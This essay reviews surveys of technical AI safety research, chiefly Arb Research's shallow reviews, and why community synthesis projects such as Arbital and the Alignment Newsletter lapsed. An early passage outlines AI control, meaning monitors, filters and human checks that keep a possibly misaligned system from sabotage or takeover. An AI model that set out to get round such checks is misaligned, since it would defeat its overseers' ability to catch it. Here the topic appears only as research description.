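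A commenter on LessWrong pointed out that the entry covered only half of the idea. People can use these tests to check whether a system is safe, but they can also surround an untrusted system with filters, monitors and human checks so that an attempted takeover is more likely to fail. Leech added a second entry for this, "Safety scaffolds", which was gone by 2024. In 2025 a broader entry on safeguards covered classifiers and monitors, with six outputs.

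By 2025 the agenda was called simply "Control". It had 22 outputs, and its list of names began with Redwood, the UK's AI Security Institute, DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. The three entries show control spreading in two years from one small organisation to the largest AI companies, which would be hard to see from any single paper. They are less helpful for judging whether control works. The 2025 entry opens with the question of whether people could get useful work from misaligned AI systems while preventing sabotage, and it has no theory of change. One reader commented that control probably makes a catastrophe more likely, because it reduces the chance of an early warning.

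Comparing editions can also mislead. *Natural abstractions* is the hypothesis that people and AI systems will end up dividing the world into similar concepts. In 2023 the theory of change was to test this, since if it held, nobody would need to worry about whether an AI system knew what people meant by "love". In 2024 it was to find the abstractions in a computation, translate them into human language, and intervene when a model used a worrying one such as deception. The 2024 text is almost word for word the theory of change that the 2023 edition gave for a neighbouring agenda, *causal abstractions*, so the editors had apparently moved a description from one entry to another rather than recorded a change of plan. In 2025 the aim was to develop a theory of how minds learn concepts. None of the three summaries gives the result of any test of the hypothesis.

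### The graveyard

Each edition has a "graveyard" of agendas that appear to be inactive. Without one, a newcomer can't tell whether an idea is new or whether people tried it and gave up. In 2025 Arb kept a separate list of agendas and organisations that were still active but had published nothing that year. Before moving most of the agendas to either list, it asked the people involved whether it had missed any work.

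In 2023 the graveyard was in a separate post, *Appendices to the live agendas*. Many of its entries record what became of an idea. "Oracle AI", the proposal to build systems that only answer questions, is "not dead so much as" everywhere, because nearly all work on language models now falls under it. Others are only names, such as "Logical inductors".

The graveyard partly helps a reader who finds iterated amplification in the Alignment Forum's old reading list and wants to know whether it held up. The appendix lists it as "IDA", with an arrow to "Critiques and recursive reward modelling", a related approach in which AI assistants help people judge other AI systems. The 2023 and 2024 editions describe recursive reward modelling as "supposedly not dead", with OpenAI expected to build it. The 2025 edition has no entry for it and says that OpenAI has no named successor to the team that was supposed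 to do the work.

So a patient reader can find out where the idea went, but not why. Finding it took some patience even in 2023, when a commenter on the main post was surprised that iterated amplification was missing from the list. It was in the other post, under its abbreviation. Another reader advised Leech to merge the two posts because splitting an index makes it harder to use, and he agreed.

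Some agendas were declared dead too early. The 2023 graveyard includes debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides to help a person judge. Its entry notes that debate went by other names by then. In 2025 debate was a live agenda again under its own name, with six outputs.

### From 200 links to 800

The 2023 edition had about 200 links, the 2024 edition about 300 and the 2025 edition about 800. Arb Research explains the last increase by saying, "We looked harder and the field has grown." It estimates that the field grows by around 20% a year. That growth alone would have raised the total from 300 to about 360, so a wider search probably accounts for most of the other 440 links.

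Before the 2024 edition came out, someone told the authors not to publish it because its length would mislead people into thinking the field had made a lot of progress. They disagreed, but put a warning near the top that activity is not the same as progress. The objection is stronger for the 2025 edition, because the list more than doubled mainly for reasons unrelated to progress.

The reviews are shallow partly because of the time available. The authors spent about an hour on each entry in 2024 and two in 2025. Two hours for each of 70 agendas comes to 140 hours, or about ten minutes for each of the 800 links if the authors did nothing else. Rohin Shah and his contributors spent about as long on eight issues of the Alignment Newsletter.

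The output lists in the 2025 edition contain 222 links for black-box safety, 202 for white-box safety, and 183 for evaluations, which test what AI systems can or tend to do. Theory has 65, and work on groups of AI systems and people has 62. One heading, for attacks on current models to see what they will do, has 57. The authors caution that these lists mostly capture "legible work on legible problems", meaning problems on which somebody can already write a paper. Theory's small share may therefore partly reflect what is easy to find and list.

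The 2025 edition also added a section on the companies. A table compares five of them by the share of staff on their safety teams, from under 5% down to under 1%, and by their average score from three outside assessments, from 51% down to 17%. Readers can learn more about how the companies treat safety from these figures than from a list of their papers.

### How Arb built the 2025 edition

The team collected links throughout the year and by hand at the start of the project. When it had about 300 links and the number was growing fast, it decided to write software. The software gathered all arXiv papers with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in the title or abstract, everything by about 120 safety researchers, all Alignment Forum posts, and LessWrong's posts on AI. The word "alignment" also brought in papers on comparing genetic sequences, which had to be filtered out. The team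 also added links from conferences, a year of Twitter, and the regular lists of four people, including the newsletter writers Johannes Gasteiger and Zvi Mowshowitz.

A language model then removed links that looked irrelevant and assigned the rest to agendas. The team gave it one simple task at a time and monitored the results, but it still left out whole kinds of work. The team therefore made the filter cautious about rejecting links, and people reviewed and reclassified every link that remained.

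Arb's description of the process contains several different totals.

| Number | What it counts |
|---|---|
| About 300 | Links collected by hand before the team wrote the software |
| Over 2,000 | Links in what Arb calls the raw scrape |
| Over 3,000, or 3,300 | Candidate links from all sources; the larger number is for the published data |
| About 700 | Links from the raw scrape that reached the review |
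| About 800 | Links in the finished review |
| 826 | The sum of the outputs listed under each heading |

The totals of 2,000 and 3,300 probably differ because the team wrote those sentences at different stages. Arb added many hand-picked links after the automatic search, which would explain much of the difference between 700 and 800. The 826 includes repeats, such as a DeepMind paper on making models more consistent that appears under both DeepMind and iterative alignment. Depending on which totals one uses, the review kept between a quarter and a third of what the team collected.

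Ten friends who work in AI safety read the roughly 80-page draft. The team then asked 50 technical researchers to check the parts they knew best. It isn't clear how many replied, but the acknowledgements name 34 people, including Jess Riedel, who had compiled the 2020 database with Angelica Deibel.

The authors say they are specialists in almost none of the subjects and used only public information. They looked for critiques by following links and citations, but think they missed a great many, partly because technical critiques are rare. They ask readers not to treat the omission of a paper or researcher as strong evidence that it is irrelevant. They expect the list will eventually be too long to make by hand, even with help from language models.

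### What readers corrected

Several researchers corrected the 2023 edition. It listed tens of thousands of dollars from the funder Lightspeed for one independent researcher, who replied that he had received no grant from anyone and that his resources "continue being 0$". Another researcher explained that a project listed under one agenda had nothing to do with it, and that the Long-Term Future Fund had funded the project retroactively. A third pointed out that a piece listed as a critique of one agenda was a summary, as its author had written in the text.

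Such mistakes are easy to make in an hour and easy for the people concerned to fix. A member of one team wrote that the team had four to eight full-time researchers and listed three more papers, and Leech promised to edit the entry. In 2024 Alex Altair, who studies the mathematics of agents, corrected the alignment problem and the target case that Arb had assigned to his group. Researchers are reliable about their own staff and funding but less reliable about their critics, and they don't correct entries for being too favorable.

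A more worrying mistake turned up in *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*. Someone familiar with the work of AE Studio, a company that tries neglected approaches to alignment, reported in the comments that the three outputs in the company's entry had correct links but invented titles. The titles sounded like the company's work but belonged to no actual paper or post. The entry also cited a critique, "The 'Alignment Bonus' is a Dangerous Mirage", that didn't seem to exist. Its address ended in "example-critique-neg-tax", plainly a placeholder.

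Another reader asked how much the authors had relied on AI. The authors answered that they had written the review entirely themselves and had described their use of language models. Among other tasks, the models had extracted details from the links and done the final formatting, and either step could have introduced the wrong titles. A full manual pass, ten readers and up to 50 specialists had missed them, and the commenter couldn't tell how many other entries had the same fault. The wrong titles did little harm, since the links still led to real work. An invented critique is worse, because readers who never follow the link will believe that somebody has argued against the agenda.

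One commenter had suggested in 2023 that the list become a community wiki, where researchers would describe their own work and the community would keep it current. The difficulty was deciding who could add an agenda. As an alternative, the commenter proposed a single post where each researcher would describe their programme in a comment and others would vote on whether it was legitimate. Either scheme would probably have prevented the AE Studio mistake, but it would also have filled the list with self-promotion, and votes on legitimacy would have favoured agendas voters already knew.

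Another proposal was a survey that would take one view of the alignment problem and explain each agenda by the assumptions it made within that view. This would have been much harder to write, because it required a deep understanding of every agenda. It would also have come closer to synthesis, since it could show which cruxes separate one agenda from another. The shallow reviews put the agendas side by side and leave that comparison to the reader.

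### Who has used the surveys

Readers value the shallow reviews. A LessWrong administrator curated the 2023 edition and wanted something similar every few months. In the annual review, one reviewer said they return to it to remember what different organisations are doing. A reader who had been away from alignment for six months found it especially useful for setting up a new research agenda. These people closely match Leech's intended audience, but their comments don't show that the list caused any project to start, change or stop.

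Leech wrote the 2023 edition without funding. Open Philanthropy and donors on the site Manifund supported the 2024 edition, and Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, paid for the 2025 edition. That it paid again suggests somebody there found the list worthwhile, but not that the list influenced any other grant. The 2024 edition was meant to show how much money each agenda had already received, but the figures were hard to get and it gives only some of them. The 2025 edition is less useful to funders here, since it names them but no longer collects the amounts. A donor can learn from it who supports unlearning research, but not whether that research is short of money, which Larks had tried to estimate for each organisation.

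The reviews' influence on other people's maps of the field is harder to trace. *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt (2025)*, by a postdoctoral researcher at CHAI, sorts the field under headings such as value learning and scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems on tasks that people can't easily judge. The researcher admits a probable bias towards familiar areas. The shallow reviews use similar headings, but these are standard terms, so the resemblance isn't evidence of borrowing.

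### Academic surveys and a possible 2026 edition

One of the 18 items on Arb's list of other reviews and maps is *AI Alignment: A Contemporary Survey*, which appears to be the journal version of a survey that Ji and colleagues first released in 2023. It starts from four qualities that an aligned system should have (robustness, interpretability, controllability and ethicality), then covers methods for training systems to have them and methods for checking and governing systems afterwards. It can teach a student how the methods work and how they relate, which ten lines on unlearning can't do. But it isn't meant to show who is working on a method this year or which ideas people have dropped, and a journal article can't be corrected the day after a commenter finds a mistake.

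Singapore AISI published *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, also on Arb's list, in July 2026 with contributions from many researchers. One part covers assessing risks, and another covers building a system, from specifying its purpose through design to verifying that it works as specified. The report also sorts research priorities by policy area, for officials deciding what to fund or ask for. A government could read it beside a shallow review to see which priorities people are already working on, though it would have to match the two sets of headings itself.

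No 2026 edition of the shallow review seems to have appeared by early December 2026. A new edition would not be late yet, because the 2025 edition covered work up to 30 November 2025 and so could not have come out before December. But there may not be another yearly edition. One of the authors told a reader who offered to help with future versions that they were thinking of making the review "real-time rather than annual".

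## Why some of these projects lapsed and others continued

Most projects built around LessWrong and the Alignment Forum since 2015 have stopped, the majority within four years. LessWrong's annual review and Arb Research's shallow reviews are the clearest exceptions. An explanation for the lapses is weak if it applies equally to these two.

| Project | Active | Who kept it going | Money | Reason given for stopping | Still usable |
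|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arbital | 2015–2017 | Andreev and a small team | Startup, with $300,000 from investors in 2016 | Too few writers, burnout | Its public text, on LessWrong |
| Larks's reviews | 2016–2021 | Larks | Not stated | None | The posts |
| Alignment Newsletter | 2018–2022 | Shah, with contributors | Optional pay for helpers from 2019 | Lack of time and motivation | 173 issues and the spreadsheet |
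| Cottier and Shah's diagram | 2019 | Cottier and Shah | Not stated | None | The drawing, without the reasons for its arrows |
| LessWrong annual review | Since 2019 | LessWrong's team | Full-time staff | Still running | Rankings and reviews |
| Riedel and Deibel's database, with Gooen's website | 2020–2021 | Two compilers, one institute | Not stated | None | Data to December 2020 |
| MTAIR | 2021–2023 | Team of sixteen at first | Laboratory funding, grants, some volunteers | None | The map and the 2023 model |
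| Center for AI Safety's newsletters | Since about 2021 | Hendrycks and co-writers | Published by a nonprofit | Still running | All issues |
| Alignment Research Dataset | 2022 to about 2023 | Kirchner and colleagues, then Stampy's volunteers | Mostly volunteers | None | 14,271 texts |
| AlignmentSearch | 2023 | Three students | Not stated | Somebody cancelled its key to OpenAI's models | Its design, in Stampy's chatbot |
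| Shallow reviews | Since 2023 | Arb Research | None in 2023, grants since | Still running | Posts, website and data |
| AMTAIR | 2025 | Meyer | Master's thesis | None | A prototype |
| Longterm Wiki | Until May 2026 | Language models and their operator | Not stated | None, only a notice | Pages, with errors |
| The Guardrail | 2026 | Dickson and a language model | Small grant | None | Archive to March 2026 |
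| Corm's database | 2026 | Corm and a language model | Not stated | Not known to have stopped | Close to 4,000 papers |

Only Andreev explained at length why he stopped. Shah gave two reasons while apologizing for a long gap, then published one more issue. Most of the other projects ended without announcement, so the explanations below rely heavily on who did the work and what it demanded of them.

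Stopping may be the usual outcome. In *Arbital postmortem*, Andreev calls the earlier projects he looked up a "huge graveyard". Most were hobbies, but some were serious, and he knew of none that had succeeded. He didn't count them, and he may have left out successful sites such as Wikipedia because they seemed too different. Still, his search suggests that the projects that continued need explaining at least as much as those that lapsed.

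### The work grows with the field

The 2025 shallow review took about 140 hours, at two hours for each of 70 agendas. As an illustration, suppose that the number of agendas grows by 20% a year, Arb Research's estimate for the whole field, and that each still takes two hours. The edition published *n* years later would then take

140 × 1.2ⁿ

hours, which is 168 after one year, 242 after three and about 350 after five. If the team kept to 140 hours, it would have about 48 minutes for each of the 174 agendas. That is less than the hour per entry that technicalities and colleagues spent in 2024, on a review they already called shallow.

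A funded team could manage 350 hours, which is about nine weeks' work for one person. A volunteer would find it much harder, since it means nearly seven hours a week all year. Shah spent at least twice that many hours on the newsletter in its first year.

The illustration could be wrong in either direction. New researchers often join an existing agenda, so the number of agendas may grow more slowly than the number of people. AI control, for example, still had a single entry after it spread from one nonprofit to several large companies. But *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* warns that its way of dividing up the field is specific to that year and will have to change, so part of the work has to be redone for every edition.

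Growth in the number of papers is a plausible reason why nobody extended Riedel and Deibel's database, since they had sorted more than 1,500 by hand for the first version. It explains the end of Shah's newsletter less well, because he was covering fewer papers when he stopped than in 2019. Arbital had too little material, with only about 30 pages on which to test its main feature.

The annual review has handled the largest measured increase, with nearly three times as many posts to sort for 2021 as for 2018. Its voters do the sorting, and a post that nobody nominates takes no further work. Growth therefore mainly threatens projects that are meant to be complete. A project that openly covers only part of the field can cover a smaller part the next year, although its readers then get less of an overview.

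### One person is indispensable

Arbital depended on Yudkowsky's judgement, and the newsletter depended on Shah's. Larks's reviews also seem to have been one person's work.

When Arbital's team took over the decisions from Yudkowsky, all three members shared responsibility for them. They debated what to build down to small details, and Andreev recalls that their pace dropped until they sorted this out. He concluded that every area of a project needs one person who is ultimately responsible for it. But when he later ran Arbital alone, he found that the project made no progress on days he couldn't work, whereas a colleague would usually have made some. A project can apply both lessons if one person decides and somebody else knows enough to continue the work.

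MTAIR lapsed even though it started with a team of sixteen. But a project can last with only one writer, such as Clark's Import AI, which had reached issue 454 by April 2026 under his name alone. A lone writer has no successor, but this matters only when the writer wants to stop.

The annual review depends less on any one person. At least four members of LessWrong's team have announced a review or its results, and the team reused the 2023 instructions word for word for 2024. A new organiser could follow them without guessing what the previous one intended. The instructions also leave voters to judge the posts. Shah could write instructions for formatting a summary, and CHAI reported in 2019 that the newsletter had standardised its processes and norms, but another writer couldn't learn to form Shah's opinions from these.

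### Many read and few contribute

Andreev's explanation is that almost everyone wanted to read Arbital's pages and almost nobody wanted to write them. The two groups also depended on each other, since writers wanted readers and readers wanted good pages. He later thought the team should have recruited bloggers who would bring their existing audience.

This can't be a general rule about volunteers, because people write thousands of LessWrong posts a year without pay. Andreev suggested a narrower version, that people will keep doing what they already do, such as blogging, but few will put in extra work on a shared model of an argument, especially if their name isn't attached to it. This is consistent with what happened at MTAIR, where few readers commented on a detailed map that somebody else had drawn.

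Commenters on the postmortem pointed out that Wikipedia is a counterexample. One guessed that it relies on a small number of people with unusual motives, and that it found them when the web had fewer other places to write. Another thought that contributing to an Arbital page took more effort than editing Wikipedia, because an Arbital page had to teach and not just collect facts. Both explanations may be right, but neither commenter tested them.

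The surviving projects need much less from their contributors. A voter in the annual review can take part by rating six posts, and 408 people voted on the posts from 2023. The shallow reviews can be published without outside help, and researchers then have a personal reason to correct how the list describes them. But Shah and Larks needed few or no contributors and still stopped, so a shortage of contributors explains Arbital's failure much better than it explains the other lapses.

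### The work earns less credit than original research

Olah and Carter list lack of credit as one cause of research debt, and it probably kept some people from editing Arbital's pages. LessWrong later tried using votes to reward good edits to its own wiki, but *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong* says this "didn't quite work out".

The same explanation fits signed work poorly. After a year of the newsletter, Shah wrote that he was best known for it and was sure it had helped his reputation. Readers praised Larks by name. The shallow reviews have received thanks, a place in the annual review's top fifty and two rounds of funding. People who write syntheses under their own names seem to get a fair amount of credit on the forums, though perhaps less at universities or when applying for research jobs.

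Medicine offers a way to test this. Some teams publish *living systematic reviews*, summaries of the evidence on a medical question that they promise to update as new studies appear. The teams can publish these updates in journals and so receive ordinary academic credit. The share of these reviews that are kept up to date would therefore be a useful base rate. If many still fell behind, lack of credit could not be the main reason such work stops.

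The comparison with medicine is limited because a medical question, such as whether a drug prevents strokes, can stay the same for decades. *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, the first of Arb's reviews, reports that the field's active agendas had changed completely in five years. Medical reviewers can therefore add new studies to an existing structure, while Arb also has to rebuild the structure. Even if medical reviews were updated often, the cause could be either the credit or the steadier subject. Most of the forum projects also never committed to a schedule.

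### The maintainer's own interest ends

Two maintainers described losing motivation. Shah was tired of the newsletter, and Andreev could not make himself work on the last version of Arbital, although he still believed in it. No other maintainer of a lapsed project described their state of mind.

Shah promised to continue for at least six months so that the newsletter could fail for good reasons, such as a lack of readers, but not because he had lost interest. He also refused to treat the weekly schedule as an obligation, because he wanted to be free to work on whatever was most pressing. That freedom was sensible for a researcher and probably helped him keep going for four years, but it also meant that when the gaps between issues grew to months in 2022, no deadline forced him to choose between finding a successor and closing the newsletter.

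The annual review's organisers have doubts too, but they settle them together at about the same time each year, and by default they run it again. The work is also seasonal, so an organiser who is tired of the review in February has until November to recover.

Arb's team gets a similar rest. After publishing the 2025 edition, one author put off a conversation about future versions until they had "recovered". Losing interest for three months ends a weekly newsletter but may not harm a yearly review. A yearly schedule is neither sufficient nor necessary for survival, though, since Larks's yearly review lapsed and Clark has published weekly for years.

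Almost any voluntary project ends when its maintainer no longer wants to continue, so saying that one lapsed through loss of interest partly just restates that it ended. Loss of interest does explain the lapse when the project had no way to continue without its maintainer.

### Money runs out

There is little evidence that projects lapsed for lack of money. Andreev never says that Arbital ran out of it. A commenter on the postmortem was surprised that it didn't explain how the company would earn money, and pointed out that a company with an income can hire people when a founder burns out. Andreev replied that the team had planned to make a lot of money, but that the path from what it was building to an income was too indirect. Money might have helped him, though a lack of it wasn't why he stopped.

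The funding explanation fits MTAIR better, since the project relied on grants after its laboratory funding ended. Nobody has said that a lack of money ended the work, but a team whose members all have other jobs can easily break up when nobody pays them for the project.

The shallow reviews began without money and attracted grants once funders could see the work. So the grants may have kept the series going, but they were also a result of its early success. If Leech had needed a grant to start, he might never have written the series.

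LessWrong has had what the EA Forum calls a "full-time, dedicated team" since its relaunch in 2017. Donors fund that team to run the forum, and the review is one of its tasks each winter, so nobody has to raise money for the review alone. This is probably the review's greatest advantage over the other projects in the table. It also means the review would be at risk if the forum lost its funding, however well the review was going.

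### The project was finished or something replaced it

Some projects did what they set out to do. Meyer's prototype produced a thesis, and Cottier and Shah meant only to publish a diagram. It may be unfair to say the diagram project lapsed, although readers were still asking for a newer version two years later.

These projects rarely had a replacement in place when they stopped. About two years passed between Larks's last review and the first shallow review, which had a different aim. Shah stopped without a successor. He had once advised a reader who wanted a yearly overview to pick papers from Larks's annual literature review and look up their summaries in his own spreadsheet. This would also have given the reader a perspective other than Shah's. By the end of July 2022, neither the review nor the spreadsheet was getting new material.

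Arbital is a partial exception. While Andreev was still working on his last version, LessWrong relaunched and took the role that Arbital's claims might have filled. He also saw less need to use mathematics to gain credibility, because by 2018 he believed that AI safety had become more widely accepted. He wrote that if he returned to the idea, he would build a site where Yudkowsky and others could explain AI safety, which was where he had started.

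### When stopping is the right decision

A project's lapse is not a loss if its maintainer has something better to do with the time. Shah quite likely did more good by stopping the newsletter. It took him eight to ten extra hours a week, and few of the paid alignment researchers in Filan's survey had used what he wrote. He went on to lead a large part of DeepMind's safety research.

Shah himself made the best reply in 2019. He thought that a project shouldn't end solely because its creator no longer considers it valuable, since its readers may know better. He had little information about what readers got from the newsletter. But his point supports offering the newsletter to somebody else, and it doesn't oblige a researcher to write summaries indefinitely.

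The harm done by a lapse also depends on how quickly the work goes out of date. LessWrong's curators wrote in *Eliezer's Lost Alignment Articles* that the Arbital pages from 2015 to 2017 "remain excellent resources" on key ideas. They had chosen those pages themselves, so they were not neutral, but an explanation of Bayes' rule stays accurate. A list of who is working on what can be badly wrong within two years. The maintainer of a reference work on concepts can therefore stop with a fairly clear conscience, while an abandoned directory will mislead users who don't check its date.

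Failing to announce a project's end is harder to excuse, because an announcement takes a few minutes. Readers of at least three of these projects asked about updates, and anyone who might have taken one over couldn't tell whether it was available. An announcement that gives reasons, like Andreev's, also shows the next person what to avoid.

### Remedies

Paying contributors got the newsletter back to a weekly schedule until most of the recruits stopped contributing. By 2021 Shah wanted any new contributor to commit to about 20 summaries, which suggests that recruiting someone to write only a few wasn't worthwhile. Payment could get help for an editor who wanted to continue, but it could not supply a new editor.

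Moving to a maintained host has been the most successful way of saving old work. By 2025 nobody could register on Arbital's original site or log in to it, and pages loaded slowly if at all. The import to LessWrong preserved Arbital's public text and brought it new readers, but did less to restart the writing. LessWrong set a higher bar for edits to the best imported pages, especially those in a single author's voice. This protects good explanations but discourages people from updating them, so they are likely to stay as Yudkowsky left them unless somebody writes a new lens.

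LessWrong had carried out a similar rescue before, when the nonprofit Ought closed the service behind the interactive predictions in LessWrong posts. LessWrong imported all the existing questions and predictions and made them read-only. In both cases the host had its own staff and reasons for staying online, so the old material no longer depended on the people who had made it. Such a rescue requires a host willing to take the material.

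Automation has mostly moved the work from collecting to checking. Arb's software gathered thousands of links for the 2025 review, but the authors still spent twice as long on each entry as they had the year before. Much of the increase was probably because they were more thorough, so it doesn't show that the software wasted their time, but the review still took a lot of work. The published list also contained invented titles. The Longterm Wiki lapsed even though language models wrote its pages.

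Small, simple automation has a better record. Shah's newsletter script didn't evaluate papers, so he had no evaluations to check. Unlike AlignmentSearch, it also didn't need an API key for someone else's model.

The Arb team is considering a further remedy, a shallow review that it would update continuously. Offers of help came quickly, and one reader suggested keeping the alumni of a research fellowship on standby to add entries. Continuous updates would correct mistakes sooner and spread the 140 hours over the year, but they would also remove the deadline and the break after it. Riedel and Deibel's database, the alignment dataset and the Longterm Wiki were all meant to receive regular updates, and none appears to have an active maintainer now.
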